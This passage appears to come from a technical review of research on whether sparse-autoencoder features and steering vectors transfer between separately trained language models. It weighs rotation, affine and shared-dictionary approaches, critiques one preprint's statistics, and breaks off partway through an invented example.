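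Kornblith and colleagues make a related objection to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Applying an invertible map to either variable doesn't change their mutual information. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers therefore equals the total information in the input. By this measure, the first layer is exactly as similar to the last layer as to itself, even though the first layer may have done almost no processing.

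A flexible map can also compute features that the network itself does not, so a successful match reveals less about the network when the map can compute more. For example, a network that stores only the pixels of a photograph has all the information needed to detect dogs. A powerful enough map could compute a dog feature from those pixels, but that would not show that the network represents dogs. A linear map cannot compute anything nonlinear, but it can still combine existing features into new ones.

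### SAE feature spaces under rotation-invariant measures

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to SAE latents. They hypothesised that large groups of latents would have the same arrangement in two models, but did not expect the models to share all their features. They compared five main pairs of related models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B.

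Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both models, using between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They then compared how the decoder directions of the remaining latents were arranged in the two models. This method compares features, as in the example with three features in the plane, rather than activation vectors.

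They used two measures, SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main components and then applies CCA. RSA lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. They shuffled the pairing at random to estimate the score expected by chance.

| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA | RSA, shuffled |
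|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version (layer 12) | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

Middle layers tended to score highest. Groups of latents for a single theme also matched well. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83 (0.15 after shuffling), and 32 latents for countries scored 0.72 (0.14 after shuffling). But for countries in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score of 0.39 was not significantly above chance.

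These results rule out chance, but they are weaker evidence for a shared rotation than the SVCCA scores suggest. Kornblith and colleagues explain that SVCCA ignores both rotations and any other linear map that leaves the set of retained components unchanged, and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) makes the same qualification. RSA uses distances, so it would detect a stretched arrangement, and its scores are much lower. This would be expected if the two feature spaces were related by a linear map rather than a rotation, but noise could also explain it. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, most decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, so the distances between them are almost equal and noise can easily change their ranking.

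The shuffled scores also suggest that SVCCA compared very few directions. For two unrelated variables measured on n items, the expected absolute correlation is about 0.8/√n. That gives 0.05 for 228 latents, 0.07 for 126 and 0.14 for 32, exactly the shuffled scores that Lan and colleagues report for groups of those sizes. Averaging over several pairs of components would have produced higher scores by chance. A score of 0.70 may therefore measure the two models' agreement along one dominant direction, not across the whole feature space.

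Lan and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a copy whose weights, apart from the embedding, were random. The similarity scores were very low, which suggests that the similarity between trained models does not come from the text alone. However, only 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, and with the SAEs they trained themselves, only 2% to 4% passed even when both models were trained.

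The ceiling on these scores is also uncertain. When Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layers of the same Pythia-70M model, the average SVCCA score was only 0.376. Two SAEs on a small one-layer model trained on children's stories scored 0.94. A score of 0.70 between different models is above the first of these ceilings and well below the second.

Because SAEs do not find the same features consistently, Lan and colleagues claim only that language models learn "weakly universal" features, meaning that parts of the models' feature spaces have similar arrangements. They borrow the term from Chughtai and colleagues and associate strong universality with "true features", fixed directions that represent the same concepts in every model. They add that the parts of the feature spaces that do not match may reflect the limits of SAEs rather than a difference between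 the models.

Latents with similar responses did not always have similar geometry. In one comparison, the paired latents had a fairly high average correlation, around 0.6, but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Removing latents that shared a partner raised the score to 0.35, so much of the discrepancy came from poor pairing. Lan and colleagues did not fit a rotation to some of the pairs and test it on the rest, which would have shown more directly whether one rotation can map many features at once.

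## The proposal that features are the same up to rotation

In a May 2026 preprint, Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, fitted rotations between the residual streams of separately trained transformers and concluded that the networks had learned the same features in different coordinates. He also described the work in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*. No one appears to have published a reply or replication by early October 2026, so the results below all come from one person's experiments.

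McCann considers Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis useful but too loosely specified to test. In his version, features and circuits recur "as rotation-equivalence classes, not as literal directions". Two networks have the same features if rotating the residual stream of one maps its feature directions onto those of the other. He calls this polymorphism, meaning that the networks compute the same function but their internal coordinates have nothing in common.

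The preprint and the post define "different features" in different ways. In the preprint, two networks have different features if their directions disagree before the rotation is applied, so a pair can have the same features in one sense and different features in another. In the post, two networks have different features only if no rotation matches their residual streams. The post's definition is better because it gives a test for having the same features that a pair of networks could fail. But it compares whole networks, and McCann does not explain how to recognise a single feature that one network has and the other lacks.

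### The networks and their SAEs

The study's smaller networks, the toy models, are two-layer transformers with 104,448 weights and a residual stream of 64 coordinates. They read strings containing three kinds of bracket. At every position, they have to output the current symbol, the number of brackets still open (capped at 8) and whether the string has broken the matching rules so far. They are small enough that McCann could assign roles to their parts. For example, one attention head averages opening minus closing brackets over the string, and the feed-forward layer after it multiplies this average by the number of symbols read to get the number of open brackets.

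He trained two groups of five toy models. In the first group, he trained seed 0 normally, then copied its final input and output weights into the other four models and kept those weights frozen during training. In the second group, he trained all the weights of each model from its own random start.

The larger networks are nine Pythia-70M models trained on the Pile from different seeds. Each has six layers and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. They probably belong to the PolyPythias, a collection for which van der Wal (2025) and six co-authors trained models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes. McCann assumes that trained transformers of one architecture compute the same function. He checked this for the toy models but gives no comparable measurement for Pythia, and van der Wal and co-authors cite earlier findings that changing the seed can significantly change the outcome of training.

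McCann trained ReLU SAEs with eight latents per coordinate at several points in the residual stream, which gives 512 latents for a toy model and 4,096 for Pythia. For the toy models, he also trained SAEs with 32 latents per coordinate. He trained the Pythia SAEs on very little text, 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256), or 16 tokens per latent. Ghosh and colleagues got mostly unrepeatable latents even with 5 million tokens. McCann gives a single figure for the text used in training and evaluation together, so he may also have evaluated the SAEs on their training tokens. He does not report how many latents fire on a typical token, so it is hard to know how sparse the dictionaries are.

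### Four thresholds for the toy models

Before analysing the toy models, McCann set four thresholds that a complete explanation of a network should meet. His explanation is seed 0 itself, with the normalisation gains folded into its weights and a role assigned to each part. The last column of the table covers the four runs that share seed 0's input and output weights, after he aligned the rest of their weights with seed 0's as closely as he could.

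| Quantity | Threshold | Seed 0 | Other seeds compared with seed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between output probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190 |
| Difference between weights (largest mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
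| Predicted and measured losses from removing a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they are equal. The first row for seed 0 compares the network's outputs with the correct answers. The network misses the threshold by a factor of 1.74, mostly because it splits its probability between neighbouring depths.

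Seed 0 passes the other three tests automatically, as McCann acknowledges, because its weights are the explanation's weights. To predict the effect of a component, he follows the gradient of the output in 32 small steps from the component's average activity to its actual activity and adds up the changes. These sum to the total change, so the prediction has to agree with the measurement. An earlier prediction from a single gradient, which needs less computation, had failed badly, with a negative correlation for three of five seeds.

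The last column is more informative, although its bottom two rows report the same measurement. Three of the four runs match seed 0's outputs closely enough to pass, and the fourth is within a factor of two of the threshold. But their weights miss the threshold by a factor of about 280, and the importance of a component in seed 0 poorly predicts its importance in the other runs. The correlations cover only ten components (eight attention heads and two feed-forward layers). With so few data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the four clearly does. Part of the failure could come from pairing the wrong heads, since the pairing depends on a poor alignment of weights. In the fully independent group, the weights differ even more, by 6.8 to 8.6, mainly in the output weights.

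McCann says these failures led him to the rotation hypothesis. But his alignment procedure had already tried rotating the residual stream, as well as reordering heads and neurons, rotating the coordinates inside each head and rescaling neurons, so a rotation can't fully explain why the weights differ. He answers that the activations match after a rotation, but that each component can produce them with many different weights.

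This may well be true, but it counts against the proposal's claim about circuits. A circuit includes the weights that connect its features. If those weights still differ after the best rotation, the circuits do not recur, even if the features do recur up to rotation.

One could reply that a better alignment exists and the search missed it. McCann tried to rule this out by looking for a rotation R that minimises

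(1 − λ) × weight error + λ × activation error

for λ = 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Every value above zero gave a rotation that was worse on both errors than the one he had found with λ = 0. He takes this as proof that further searching would not help. In fact it shows that the search had failed. At λ = 0.1, the rotation from λ = 0 has a smaller weight error and a smaller activation error, so it also has a smaller total, and the search should have found something at least as good. At λ = 1, only the activation error counts, and a Procrustes fit gives its exact minimum. At λ = 10 and 100, the formula as printed multiplies the weight error by a negative number, which rewards mismatched weights. A much better alignment could still exist.

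The four thresholds also support the rest of the work less than the post implies. McCann stresses that he set them before seeing any results, which is good practice, but none of them concerns SAEs, steering or the distribution of rotations, and he formed the rotation hypothesis after the networks had failed.

### Moving an SAE from one network to another

In the central experiment, McCann applied an SAE trained on one network to the activations of another, first unchanged and then after a Procrustes fit. For the toy models, the activations came from 1,024 sequences. The table gives the range of explained variance across positions in the network and the distance of the fitted rotation R from the identity.

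| Networks | EV without rotation | EV after rotation | Distance from identity | Typical for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | negative at every internal position | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Toy, independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70M | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |

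In the first group, the larger SAEs scored even lower without rotation, down to −6.56. After rotation, the standard SAEs came within 0.025 of their score on their own network. On Pythia, every position from the output of layer 2 onward had a negative score without rotation. After rotation, the scores were highest in the middle of the network and lowest before its first layer.

We would expect the SAE to fail without rotation when the networks are trained independently, because its encoder directions from one network pick out arbitrary mixtures of features in another. A difference in means could also account for much of the failure. Suppose each network's activations have a total variance of 1 around a mean vector of length 1, and the two mean vectors are perpendicular. An SAE that ignored its input and always returned the first network's mean would have an average squared error of 1 + 2 =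 3 on the second network. Its explained variance would be −2, which is close to the worst score on Pythia. McCann subtracts the means before fitting the rotation but does not report the effect of correcting only the means.

The recovery after rotation looks much more impressive, and McCann concludes from it that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation. Overfitting is not the main worry, because a rotation of 512 coordinates has only 130,816 free parameters, while 65,536 activation vectors contain about 33.6 million numbers. A baseline that McCann ran himself raises a more serious problem.

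### Gaussian noise scores almost as well

McCann also gave the toy SAEs random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The covariance measures how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. These vectors don't correspond to any text, but the SAEs with eight latents per coordinate still reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 at the internal positions.

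He offers this to show how badly the uncorrected transfer fails, since even noise does better. But it also weakens the corrected result, because after rotation the other seeds' activations score 0.976 to 0.990, at most 0.05 more than noise. Almost all of the recovery could therefore come from a rotation that lines up the directions of high and low variance, whether or not the networks share any features.

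Explained variance can't detect the difference because it compares each activation vector with its own reconstruction, not with the other network's vector for the same token.

| Token | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

An SAE with one latent along each axis reconstructs both networks perfectly, with an explained variance of 1. Yet the first latent has activations 2, 2, 0, 0 in network 1 and 2, 0, 2, 0 in network 2. These are uncorrelated, so we couldn't use what the latent represents in one network to predict when it fires in the other. A Procrustes fit can't help either, because after we subtract the means, every rotation fits these four pairs equally badly.

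A Procrustes fit can produce a useful rotation even between unrelated networks, so it may not reveal that they are unrelated. When a few directions carry most of the variance in each network, they dominate the matrix from which the fit computes its rotation, even if the inputs are mismatched. The rotation then tends to map the high-variance directions of one network onto those of the other, possibly with their signs flipped. Flipped signs have little effect on an SAE that reconstructs Gaussian noise well, because such noise is symmetric around its mean.

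McCann reports the noise baseline only for the toy models, so we do not know how much of the recovery on Pythia it could explain. A high score may mean little on Pythia too, because at least one position there had a mean explained variance of 0.75 before any rotation, even though McCann says the networks' coordinates at that position differ by a random rotation. In principle, an SAE with eight times as many latents as coordinates has more than enough directions to reconstruct vectors unlike those it was trained on.

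A more direct measure would be the share of the variance in one network's activations that the other network's rotated activations explain, token by token. The Procrustes fit already produces this number, but the preprint doesn't give it.

### Whether the same latents fire on the same tokens

McCann did run one test that depends on individual tokens. He passed two networks' activations on the same tokens through the same SAE and computed the correlation between each latent's activity on the first network and its activity on the second. If the networks have the same features up to a rotation, rotating the second network's activations should bring these correlations close to 1.

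On Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.009–0.075 to 0.252–0.437, depending on the position in the network. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to 15–51%. In the first toy group, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74.

This is the best evidence in the study that the networks share something beyond their covariance. If they had nothing in common, rotating their activations would have left the correlations near zero. But the shared part is modest, since a correlation of 0.437 means a latent's activity on one network predicts 19% of the variance of its activity on the other, and a correlation of 0.252 means 6%. These averages also don't show how many different features the networks share, because several latents could respond to the same dominant direction.

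McCann describes the shortfall as a small remainder and attributes it to shared input and output weights, which hold some directions in place. The Pythia seeds share no such weights, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. He also mentions a component that is not a rotation, which is a more plausible explanation. If two networks differ by a linear map that stretches some directions, even the best rotation will leave many features misaligned.

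Wang and colleagues reported an average of 0.725 for two Pythia seeds, but they picked each latent's best match from many candidates, while McCann compared each latent only with itself, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that two runs may share more features than a rotation can map from one to the other.

McCann claims that the best map between runs is "not merely affine but orthogonal" (an affine map is a linear map plus a constant shift). His experiments don't support this, because he didn't fit an affine map for comparison. He also remarks that the fitted R is exactly orthogonal, but a Procrustes fit can only return an orthogonal matrix.

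### How random the rotation is

In the post, McCann asks readers to scrutinize above all the claim that R is a uniform random rotation, drawn from the Haar distribution. The evidence is that R's distance from the identity on Pythia is 31.99, where theory predicts 32.00, and that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the eigenvalues gives p ≈ 1.000. McCann computed these from 56 rotations, which map eight seeds onto the first at seven positions each.

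Neither result is evidence about whether the networks share features, because symmetry alone can make the best rotation between two unrelated networks Haar-distributed. The eigenvalue test is also too easy to pass because the eigenvalues of a rotation repel each other.

Another apparently precise agreement is a coincidence. The average cosine of the eigenvalue angles was 0.0006, which McCann says matches the Haar prediction to four decimal places. But the true prediction is 0, because the average cosine is the trace divided by 512, and the trace of a Haar rotation averages zero. His predicted value of 0.0006 comes from ten simulated rotations (5,120 eigenvalues), and the average over ten such rotations typically differs from 0 by about 0.0006 by chance.

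The test against permutations is more successful. The nearest permutation matrix is 29.6 away from R. If R only reordered the coordinates and flipped about half of their signs, as Adam's symmetry would allow, a permutation could match the coordinates that kept their sign, and the distance would be at most about √512, or 22.6. So the measurement also rules out a random signed permutation.

For the independent toy models, his own figures count against a Haar rotation, although he describes the distance of 10.80 as matching the expected 11.31 to within 5%. The squared distance is 2d − 2 tr(R), so with d = 64 the trace is (128 − 116.6)/2 = 5.7. A Haar rotation's trace has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 5.7 would almost never occur by chance. The trace is probably this large because all the toy models use the same fixed encoding of token positions, which takes up six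 dimensions. If R left those six dimensions unchanged and was random otherwise, its trace would be about 6.

The distance from the identity can also be large when the features have barely moved. McCann compared a toy model at training step 30,000 with the same model at step 58,000. An SAE from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) worked fairly well on the other without rotation, with an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 at every position. Yet the fitted R at the input was 10.4 from the identity, almost as far as a random rotation.

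This makes sense if the activations use only some of the dimensions. The toy models have nine meaningful symbols and six dimensions of position, so the activations at the input vary in at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions. The data don't determine how to rotate the other 49, so the fit rotates them more or less arbitrarily. The same problem probably affects Pythia before its first layer, where McCann describes the activations as "extremely low-rank". A random-looking R may therefore partly describe directions that the networks hardly use.

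McCann doesn't test a stronger prediction, that if two networks differ by a rotation of the residual stream, the same rotation should work at every layer. He fits a new rotation at each position and does not report whether the seven rotations for a pair of networks agree. If they disagree in directions with substantial variance, the networks do not differ by a rotation of the stream in the sense of the symmetry argument.

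### Decoder directions that match too well

According to McCann, studies of SAE universality have relied on the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of two SAEs, but Wang and colleagues, for example, compared activations. McCann measured cosine similarity too, matching each latent in one Pythia SAE to the latent in another seed's SAE with the most similar decoder direction. At the intermediate layers, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99% of latents had a match above 0.5. At the last position, 62% had a match above 0.5.

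These numbers contradict the proposal that the features of different networks point in different directions until someone applies a rotation. He made the comparison without rotating anything, so if the decoder directions represent features, the features already point in the same directions.

The agreement is far too high to be an accident. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. A normally distributed number has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of lying more than 3.58 standard deviations above its mean, so 4,096 independent draws have roughly an even chance of including at least one such value. The best match among 4,096 directions therefore typically has a cosine of

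3.58/√512 ≈ 0.16.

This is true even if the two networks have exactly the same features, because a Haar rotation sends each feature to a random direction. A match above 0.5 would be more than 11 standard deviations from the mean, so it would practically never happen. For the toy models, with 512 latents in 64 dimensions, the best match should be about 0.37, but the reported average is 0.89. Shared input and output weights might explain some of that excess in the first toy group, but the Pythia models share no weights.

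McCann explains the puzzle by saying that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame. This can't be right if the latents represent features. A rotation applies to both encoder and decoder directions, so if R maps the second network's activations onto the first's, it should also map the second SAE's decoder directions onto the first's. But if two sets of directions match at 0.92, they would no longer match after randomly rotating one of them.

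The decoders also agree better across networks than SAEs usually do within one network. EleutherAI compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different starting weights. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, and 0.33 for latents whose partners differed. ReLU SAEs like McCann's tend to agree more than TopK SAEs, which could explain a somewhat higher figure. But McCann's SAEs agree more even though they were trained on separate networks, which should lower the agreement.

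A simple explanation would be that all the SAEs started from the same random weights. Suppose each decoder direction moved about 16 degrees during training, and the movements in the two SAEs were unrelated. Each direction would then have a cosine of 0.96 with its starting point, and the two trained directions would have a cosine of 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 with each other. Latents that never fired would have received no training signal for their decoder directions, so those directions could have stayed where they began. With only 16 training tokens per latent, small movements are plausible. The Gemma 2 study that Paulo and Belrose questioned is an earlier example of SAEs sharing their starting weights.

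This explanation is an inference from the numbers. McCann does not state how he initialised the SAEs, and an error in the comparison could also have produced the high cosines. Inspecting the starting weights in his code would settle the question.

If the SAEs did share their starting weights, the explained variance and firing correlations, like the decoder comparison, would be weak evidence about features. The latents would still lie close to their random starting directions, so many of them would not represent features of the network. A dictionary of mostly random directions could still reconstruct activations well if enough latents fired at once. The high explained variance would then show only that the two networks' activations have a similar overall shape after rotation, and the firing correlations would compare the activations along partly arbitrary directions.

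### Steering vectors

McCann claims in the abstract that one Procrustes fit transfers both SAE dictionaries and steering vectors between networks. To build a steering vector, he took the difference between a network's average activations on inputs with some property and on contrasting inputs. He then added this vector, at various strengths, to the activations of the original network and of the networks trained from other seeds.

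In the first toy group, one vector changed the network's count of open brackets almost equally in the original network and the others, with an effect ratio of 1.02 at strength 2. A second vector, meant to suppress the signal that a string has broken the rules, needed about four times the strength in the other networks. A third, which amplified the response to closing brackets, did nothing at strength 0.5 in the original network but lowered accuracy in the others by 0.183. McCann explains the differences by how much of each vector lies in directions that the shared input and output weights fix.

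On Pythia, he built vectors for sentiment, for the size of numbers and for which of two names a sentence favours, using 20 sentences for each side of the contrast. All three changed the output of networks trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10.0 times as much as they changed the original network's. He calls this inverted transfer, and writes in the post that the direction steers the other networks "the opposite way".

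The measurements can't show an inversion, because McCann measured the effect on Pythia as a KL divergence, which is never negative and reflects how much the output changed but not in which direction. A vector that made the text more positive could score the same as one that made it more negative or turned it into nonsense. The rotation hypothesis doesn't predict an inversion either. After a random rotation of 512 coordinates, a steering vector and its counterpart in the other network typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely. The unrotated vector should therefore push the second network in an unrelated direction, which could easily change its output more than a vector built for that network would.

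The obvious next step is to rotate the steering vectors with R and apply them again. McCann recommends this to practitioners but does not report testing it. The preprint lists successful transfer after rotation among its predictions and calls it "confirmed qualitatively", but it cites only the failure without rotation. *Features of SAEs are universal* more accurately lists the improvement as untested. It also states as fact that methods for editing a network's weights do not transfer between runs even after the rotation, though McCann did not test any.

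### Rotations during training

McCann also applies the hypothesis to a single training run, comparing the layer 3 activations of a Pythia-70M model after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps. An SAE that scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The remaining loss of 0.18 is larger than any he reports for the standard SAEs on the toy models.

The fitted rotation between the two checkpoints was at a distance of 16.81 from the identity, compared with 32 for independent runs. Almost all rotations of 512 coordinates are at a distance very close to 32, and only a vanishing fraction are as near as 16.81. The two checkpoints therefore still have much of their coordinate system in common, as one would expect of a network that has changed gradually. He infers that one training run covers about half of the space of rotations, but this mistakenly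 treats half the distance as half the space.

In the toy model, the distance fell from 10.4 at the input to about 3 near the output. McCann attributes this to the output weights, which constrain the later directions. But the arbitrary rotation of unused dimensions inflates the distance at the input, so the trend could equally reflect how many dimensions the activations use at each depth.

### The author's conditions and limits

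In the post, McCann predicts that for models with at least 10 billion parameters, SAEs will transfer better between runs after a rotation, and that the rotation's distance from the identity will be near √(2d). He would regard the hypothesis as false if someone found a pair of such models for which the rotation did not improve explained variance.

This test is very easy to pass. Without correction, explained variance is usually negative, so almost any adjustment that brings the means and covariances closer together would improve it. Two models with no features in common could pass. He also says one could run the test on any pair of models with public weights, but a rotation requires both residual streams to have the same number of coordinates, and a Procrustes fit requires activations for the same text.

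His other predictions are more demanding. The rotation between checkpoints should shrink steadily towards the output of the network, rotated steering vectors should work better than unrotated ones, and no joint alignment should bring the weights of two runs within his threshold. The steering prediction is the most useful because it concerns what a direction does in the second network. The prediction about weights is awkward because a persistent mismatch between circuits would count as support for the proposal that circuits recur.

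McCann acknowledges several limits. He has tested no model with more than 71 million parameters, and the bracket task is artificial. The toy models in his main group share input and output weights, which makes their weights easier to compare than those of independent runs. His count of component effects covers ten components in a toy model, and repeating it in full for a model with billions of parameters would take too much compute. He describes the Pythia checkpoint comparison as a single data point, from one layer of one model, and warns in the post that it "should not be taken seriously without further study".

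## Other attempts to carry features from one network to another

McCann fitted rotations but no looser map, so his results can't show whether one would carry features across better. Other researchers have fitted affine maps or trained one dictionary for several networks at once. Most of them compared networks of different designs, which are less likely to differ only by a rotation than two networks trained with the same recipe.

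### A rotation between seeds of an image classifier

*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares three ResNet-18 image classifiers that differ only in seed, using the 512 numbers that each produces just before its output layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the same coordinate in two networks averaged 0.005. After a Procrustes fit it averaged 0.902, so a coordinate in one network predicted roughly 81% of the variance of its counterpart. A looser map could therefore explain at most about another fifth of the variance.

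This is a much better match than the firing correlations McCann found on Pythia, but it comes from an easier case. The last layer of a classifier mostly separates the classes, and Kornblith and colleagues found that two such layers share a part with about as many dimensions as there are classes. A rotation may only have to line up those few directions. The map was also slightly less constrained than a rotation, because the fit used coordinates rescaled to equal variance. The networks trained from different seeds also couldn't have differed by an arbitrary rotation, because a ReLU keeps all these activations from being negative, and rotating such a vector usually produces negative entries.

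### Networks of different widths

A rotation is a square matrix, so it can't map between networks of different widths. Pythia-70M, for example, has 512 coordinates in its residual stream, while Pythia-160M has 768. The closest substitute is a 768-by-512 matrix that preserves lengths and angles. Its outputs all lie in a 512-dimensional subspace of the wider stream, so it can't reproduce anything the wider network represents outside that subspace. In the other direction, a linear map from 768 coordinates to 512 sends at least 256 dimensions to zero.

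McCann's criterion could still hold in a weaker form, in which the wider network contains a rotated copy of the narrower one. But containment holds in only one direction, so it is not an equivalence relation, and features would no longer fall into the equivalence classes he proposes.

### Affine maps between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between language models of different sizes from the same family. For each pair, they trained one map in each direction. Training minimised the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty if applying one after the other did not return the original vector.

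They tested the maps by stitching. The first layers of one model process the text, the map converts the resulting activations, and the remaining layers of the other model predict the next token. The table gives the average loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
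| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models and conclude that the models share features despite their different sizes. They attribute the shortfall to the weaker model of each pair. That explanation fits the stitch from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. But in the other five cases, the stitched model does worse than either original model, so the map itself must add to the loss. The stitch from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has a loss 0.76 higher than that of the smaller model, which means it typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that the smaller model does.

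Mapping the smaller model's activations into the wider model's activation space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weak evidence for shared features, because a map that appended 256 zeros and another that removed them would not raise the loss at all, whatever the wider model had learned.

### What the affine maps transferred

Because an affine map can be absorbed into an SAE's weights, Chen and colleagues could use a small model's SAE on a large one. They combined the SAE's encoder with the map from the large model to the small one, and its decoder with the map back. Between the Gemma models, the transferred SAEs explained 58% to 79% of the variance, far less than an SAE trained on the larger model. McCann got 85% to 99% with rotations between Pythia models trained from different seeds, but those models had the same width. Chen and colleagues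 partly blame their lower figures on the Gemma models' difference in width, since a transferred SAE can only detect and write features in a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's residual stream.

The transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from transferred weights reached an explained variance of around 0.9 with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights, even including the computation used to fit the maps. Its decoder directions also changed less during training. But an SAE trained this way is not independent of the smaller network's SAE, so comparing the two would overstate how similar the networks' features are.

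Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, transferred well. Across eight yes-or-no tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on the converted activations of Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. This is an easy test for a map to pass, because a probe uses only the directions relevant to its task.

Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which McCann recommended but did not try. They tested vectors meant to make Gemma answer in another European language on 163 prompts that contained no instruction to do so. The transferred vectors worked on average, but for some languages they worked about as well as vectors built in the target model, and for others hardly at all. Transfer tended to work better for more frequent languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

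Individual latents showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change their content but keep their structure. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version, as a detector for the last comma in a list would, and semantic otherwise. They correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction across the two GPT-2 models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, the larger model represents some things that the smaller one doesn't, and a map between the two can't add them.

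These experiments show that an affine map carries many features between models of one family. Chen and colleagues do not compare it with a map that preserves lengths and angles, so the experiments don't show whether the map has to stretch some directions more than others.

### One dictionary for several networks

Another approach is to give several networks a common dictionary instead of converting one network's activations into another's. The crosscoder, an early version of this idea, takes in the activations of all the networks at once. As *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) sets out, for two networks A and B it computes

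z = ReLU(E_A a + E_B b + c)

and then reconstructs each network's activation vector from z with a separate decoder. Each latent has a single activity that depends on both networks, so one can't ask whether its activity in A agrees with its activity in B.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary that takes in one vision network's activations and reconstructs those of any other. *SPARC* (2025) gives each network its own encoder but makes all the encoders activate the same latents for a given input.

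In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The first three have 2,048 coordinates in their residual streams and Gemma has 1,152. The models also split text into tokens differently ("1989" might be one token in one model and two in another), so the researchers compared activations only at points where all four had processed exactly the same text.

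Each model has its own encoder into 32,768 shared latents and its own decoder out of them. In half the training steps, the four encoders' activities are scaled to equal length and added, and the 128 latents with the highest totals become active for every model. In the other half, one randomly chosen model's encoder determines the active latents for all four. The loss penalises errors in reconstructing a model's activations both from its own latents and from another model's.

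When each model selects its latents alone, the shared dictionary explains 0.803 of the variance on average. Separate SAEs trained for each model explain 0.831, so the shared dictionary retains 96.6% of that. On the same data, the universal SAE reached 0.760, SPARC 0.613 and a crosscoder 0.574.

### A shared code against the best affine map

Ognev and colleagues tested how well the dictionary carries activations between models by encoding text with one model and decoding it into another's residual stream. An early version of the dictionary explained 0.726 of the target's variance on average, compared with 0.610 for ridge regression, which finds a linear map while penalising large weights. The dictionary explained more variance than ridge regression for all twelve ordered pairs of models, by 0.085 to 0.179.

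Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map fits at least as well as the best rotation. The ridge map was fitted to 1.7 million positions, about 830 for each of the 2,048 weights used to predict one coordinate, so overfitting can't have reduced its accuracy much. If even this map explains only 0.610 of the variance between two models, a single rotation can't be enough to convert one model's activations into the other's.

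The models may still have the same features. In a small invented example, network A has one coordinate and network B has two.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Best affine prediction of B from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | (1.75, −0.25) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | −1 | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1.25) |
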